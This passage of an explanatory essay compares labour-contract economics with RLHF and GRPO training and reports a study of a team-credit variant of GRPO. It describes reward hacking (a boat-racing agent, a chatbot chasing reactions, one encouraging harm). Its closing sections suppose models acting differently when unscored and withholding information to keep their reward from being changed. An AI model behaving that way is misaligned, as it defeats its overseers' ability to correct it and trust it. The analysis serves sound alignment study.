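where 0.28/σ is how much a little extra effort raises the chance of winning an even contest. More luck makes effort matter less, so the prize gap has to grow to keep effort at the same level. When a unit of output is worth 1, the best gap is 3.54σ. Noise therefore calls for stronger rewards here, and for weaker ones in the linear contract. The difference arises because the workers in this version don't mind risk.

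These contests also fail when there is too little luck. Suppose effort e costs e²/2, so that the best effort is 1 and costs 0.5. At σ = 0.2, the prizes would be 1.35 and 0.65. If both workers made the best effort, each would win 1 on average, or 0.5 after the cost of effort. A worker who did nothing would almost certainly lose but would still collect 0.65, so the two would not both work hard. Preference labels have a similar weakness when raters never disagree.

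Lazear and Rosen prove that the best contest and the best piece rate (pay per unit of output) produce the same effort from workers who don't mind risk. The choice between them depends on whether rank or output is cheaper to measure, and it is often easier to see who did better than by how much. Developers collect preference pairs for much the same reason. But RLHF trains the policy on estimates of how far apart the answers are, rather than simply giving the winning answer a prize.

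Ranking people also avoids the problem of compressed ratings. Supervisors tend to avoid low grades, so most employees end up with similar scores. If a rating rises by only half a point for each unit of effort while its error variance stays at 1, it is as uninformative as a rating that rises by a full point and has an error variance of 4. In the linear contract with r = c = 1, effort under the best bonus rate then drops from 0.5 to 0.2. If the error shrank in proportion to the scale, compression would do no harm, because the employer could double the bonus rate.

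Ranking employees restores the spread between them but gives the same prize for a trivial difference as for a large one. GRPO does the same with groups of two answers, because dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference. If poem A is 0.1 points better than poem B and each score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, A gets the higher score 76% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, A gets the higher score 53% of the time, and the average push toward A is only about a ninth as strong. In Lazear and Rosen's model, the employer would offset this weakening with a larger gap between prizes.

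### When GRPO becomes a tournament

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score. With an ordinary reward model, this doesn't make the answers compete with one another, at least before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The reward model scores each answer alone, and the policy samples the answers independently, so the group mean is only an estimate of the policy's average score. Subtracting it reduces the noise without changing the direction of the expected update.

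Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that this changes when an answer's reward depends on the rest of its group. Darling, the method that multiplies quality by difference in meaning, uses a reward of this kind. An unusual answer then raises the rewards of its neighbours, which raises the mean that GRPO subtracts. For a group of G answers, the expected update is proportional to

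average of [own(y) + a × others(y)] ∇ log π(y | x)

where own(y) is the expected reward of answer y, and others(y) is the total expected reward of the other answers when y is in the group. To improve the group's total reward, a should be 1. GRPO makes it −1/(G − 1), so an answer loses credit for helping its neighbours. With an ordinary reward, others(y) is the same for every answer, and the term drops out.

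The effect is easiest to see with a reward that should make the policy match the raters' 55 to 45 split. Each poem earns twice its target share, minus the share of the other poems in the group that are of the same kind. In a group of two, the rewards are:

| Poems in the group | Rewards | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0 and 0 |
| A and B | 1.10 and 0.90 | +0.10 and −0.10 |
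| B and B | −0.10 and −0.10 | 0 and 0 |

The mixed group earns by far the most, but the subtraction removes that advantage, leaving only A's small lead over B. The policy ends up writing A every time. The paper's formula gives a policy that would write A 65% of the time with groups of four and 62% with groups of eight. Without the subtraction, the figure would be 60%. Larger groups bring GRPO closer to 60%, but never to the target of 55%.

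Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with what it adds to the group's reward. They tested it on survey questions by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of opinion in different countries. The table shows the squared error on new questions, which was 0.197 before training.

| Method | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
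| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, GRPO moved the model further from human opinion than before training. With larger groups, it moved the model slightly closer, but its error was still more than twice that of Team-GRPO.

Results on open-ended prompts were more mixed. With groups of two and a reward for both quality and difference, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers in ten attempts from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. But the average quality of a single answer was higher with GRPO, at 9.04 against 8.51. GRPO would therefore be better for a user who asks once, and Team-GRPO for one who wants several ideas. The researchers trained without a KL penalty, which would have slowed the drop in distinct answers. The gap between the two methods was smaller with groups of eight.

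According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, the economist Edward Lazear argued that firms should pay workers more equally where cooperation matters. An employee who competes with colleagues for a prize gains nothing by helping them. GRPO also rewards relative performance, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and so answers that score above the average become more common.

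### Gaps in contracts and reward functions

Both workers and trained programs can game the measurements that determine their rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) describe a program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game with points as the reward. The program circled a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race. Similarly, Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because this earned Love reactions.

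Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such failures are a normal result of writing instructions in advance. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation, which is impossible in practice. They see similar reasons for the gaps in contracts and in reward functions:

| Contracts | Reward functions |
|---|---|
| The parties can't foresee every situation | The designers can't foresee every side effect |
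| Careful drafting is expensive | Careful engineering is expensive |
| Courts can't verify some facts | No known method can learn some goals |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | The designers expect to revise the reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also apply the multitask model to a self-driving car. Engineers can reliably reward the car for reaching its destination quickly, but can only unreliably reward it for being considerate to other drivers. A weaker reward for speed may therefore produce better driving, because it gives the unreliable reward more influence. This is another reason, unrelated to risk, to weaken a reward, and here the weakened reward is the accurate one.

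Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker walks around it because breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot with the same reward and no other guidance would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think designers can write all the relevant norms into a machine, since norms vary between communities and situations. They suggest building machines that can consult those norms as people do.

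Modern language models have an advantage over that robot because their training text includes a great deal about vases and what people think of those who break them. The KL penalty helps preserve what the models learned from that text, though a reward that consistently favours breaking a norm can still override it.

### Incentive and reinforcement

An employee who hears about a new bonus can change behaviour before anyone has earned it, but a policy usually has to produce an answer before a reward can make that answer more common. If the reference model writes a certain kind of answer once in a million attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in 100,000 samples. Even an enormous reward for it could then have no effect, unless training on related answers made it more likely.

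The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes this point more generally, describing reward as something that shapes an agent's habits of thought. For example, rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens whatever processes led it to notice trash and put it away. On this view, the robot won't come to value the reward signal above all else, and the size of the reward doesn't measure how good the outcome is. A later essay, *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, defends the narrower claim that a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily act to maximize its reward function.

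The narrower claim is easier to defend, and it is compatible with the failures seen in RLHF. A policy can learn to flatter users without any concept of a reward model, because training made flattering answers more common. A reward that favours the wrong answers is therefore still a problem, even if the policy isn't pursuing the reward.

The difference between incentive and reinforcement matters more when all rewards are equal. In the simplest linear contract, an employee with no bonus makes no effort, whereas a policy whose answers all score the same stays near the reference model and answers as well as before. The contrast is weaker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask version, where employees on a fixed wage still do the work they enjoy and follow instructions about how to divide their time.

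One objection is that capable language models may come to resemble employees more closely. If a model sometimes works out what its scorer is likely to reward and writes that, the habit would earn high scores on many prompts, so training would strengthen it along with the individual answers. The model could then respond to a reward it had only read about. It could also behave differently when it expected nobody to score its answers, as some employees do when the supervisor leaves.

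A policy without foresight can learn part of this. The chatbot in Williams's simulations, for example, learned to give harmful encouragement only to the users who rewarded it, but it first had to receive feedback from those users. A model with foresight could recognize an unscored situation it had never seen in training.

Such a model might also act to preserve its own reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a robot that expects people to rewrite its reward might withhold information from them to prevent the change. They compare this to renegotiating a contract, where the old terms determine what an employee can demand for accepting new ones. Even for a model like this, new noise in the reward would require no extra compensation unless training had also made the model risk-averse.
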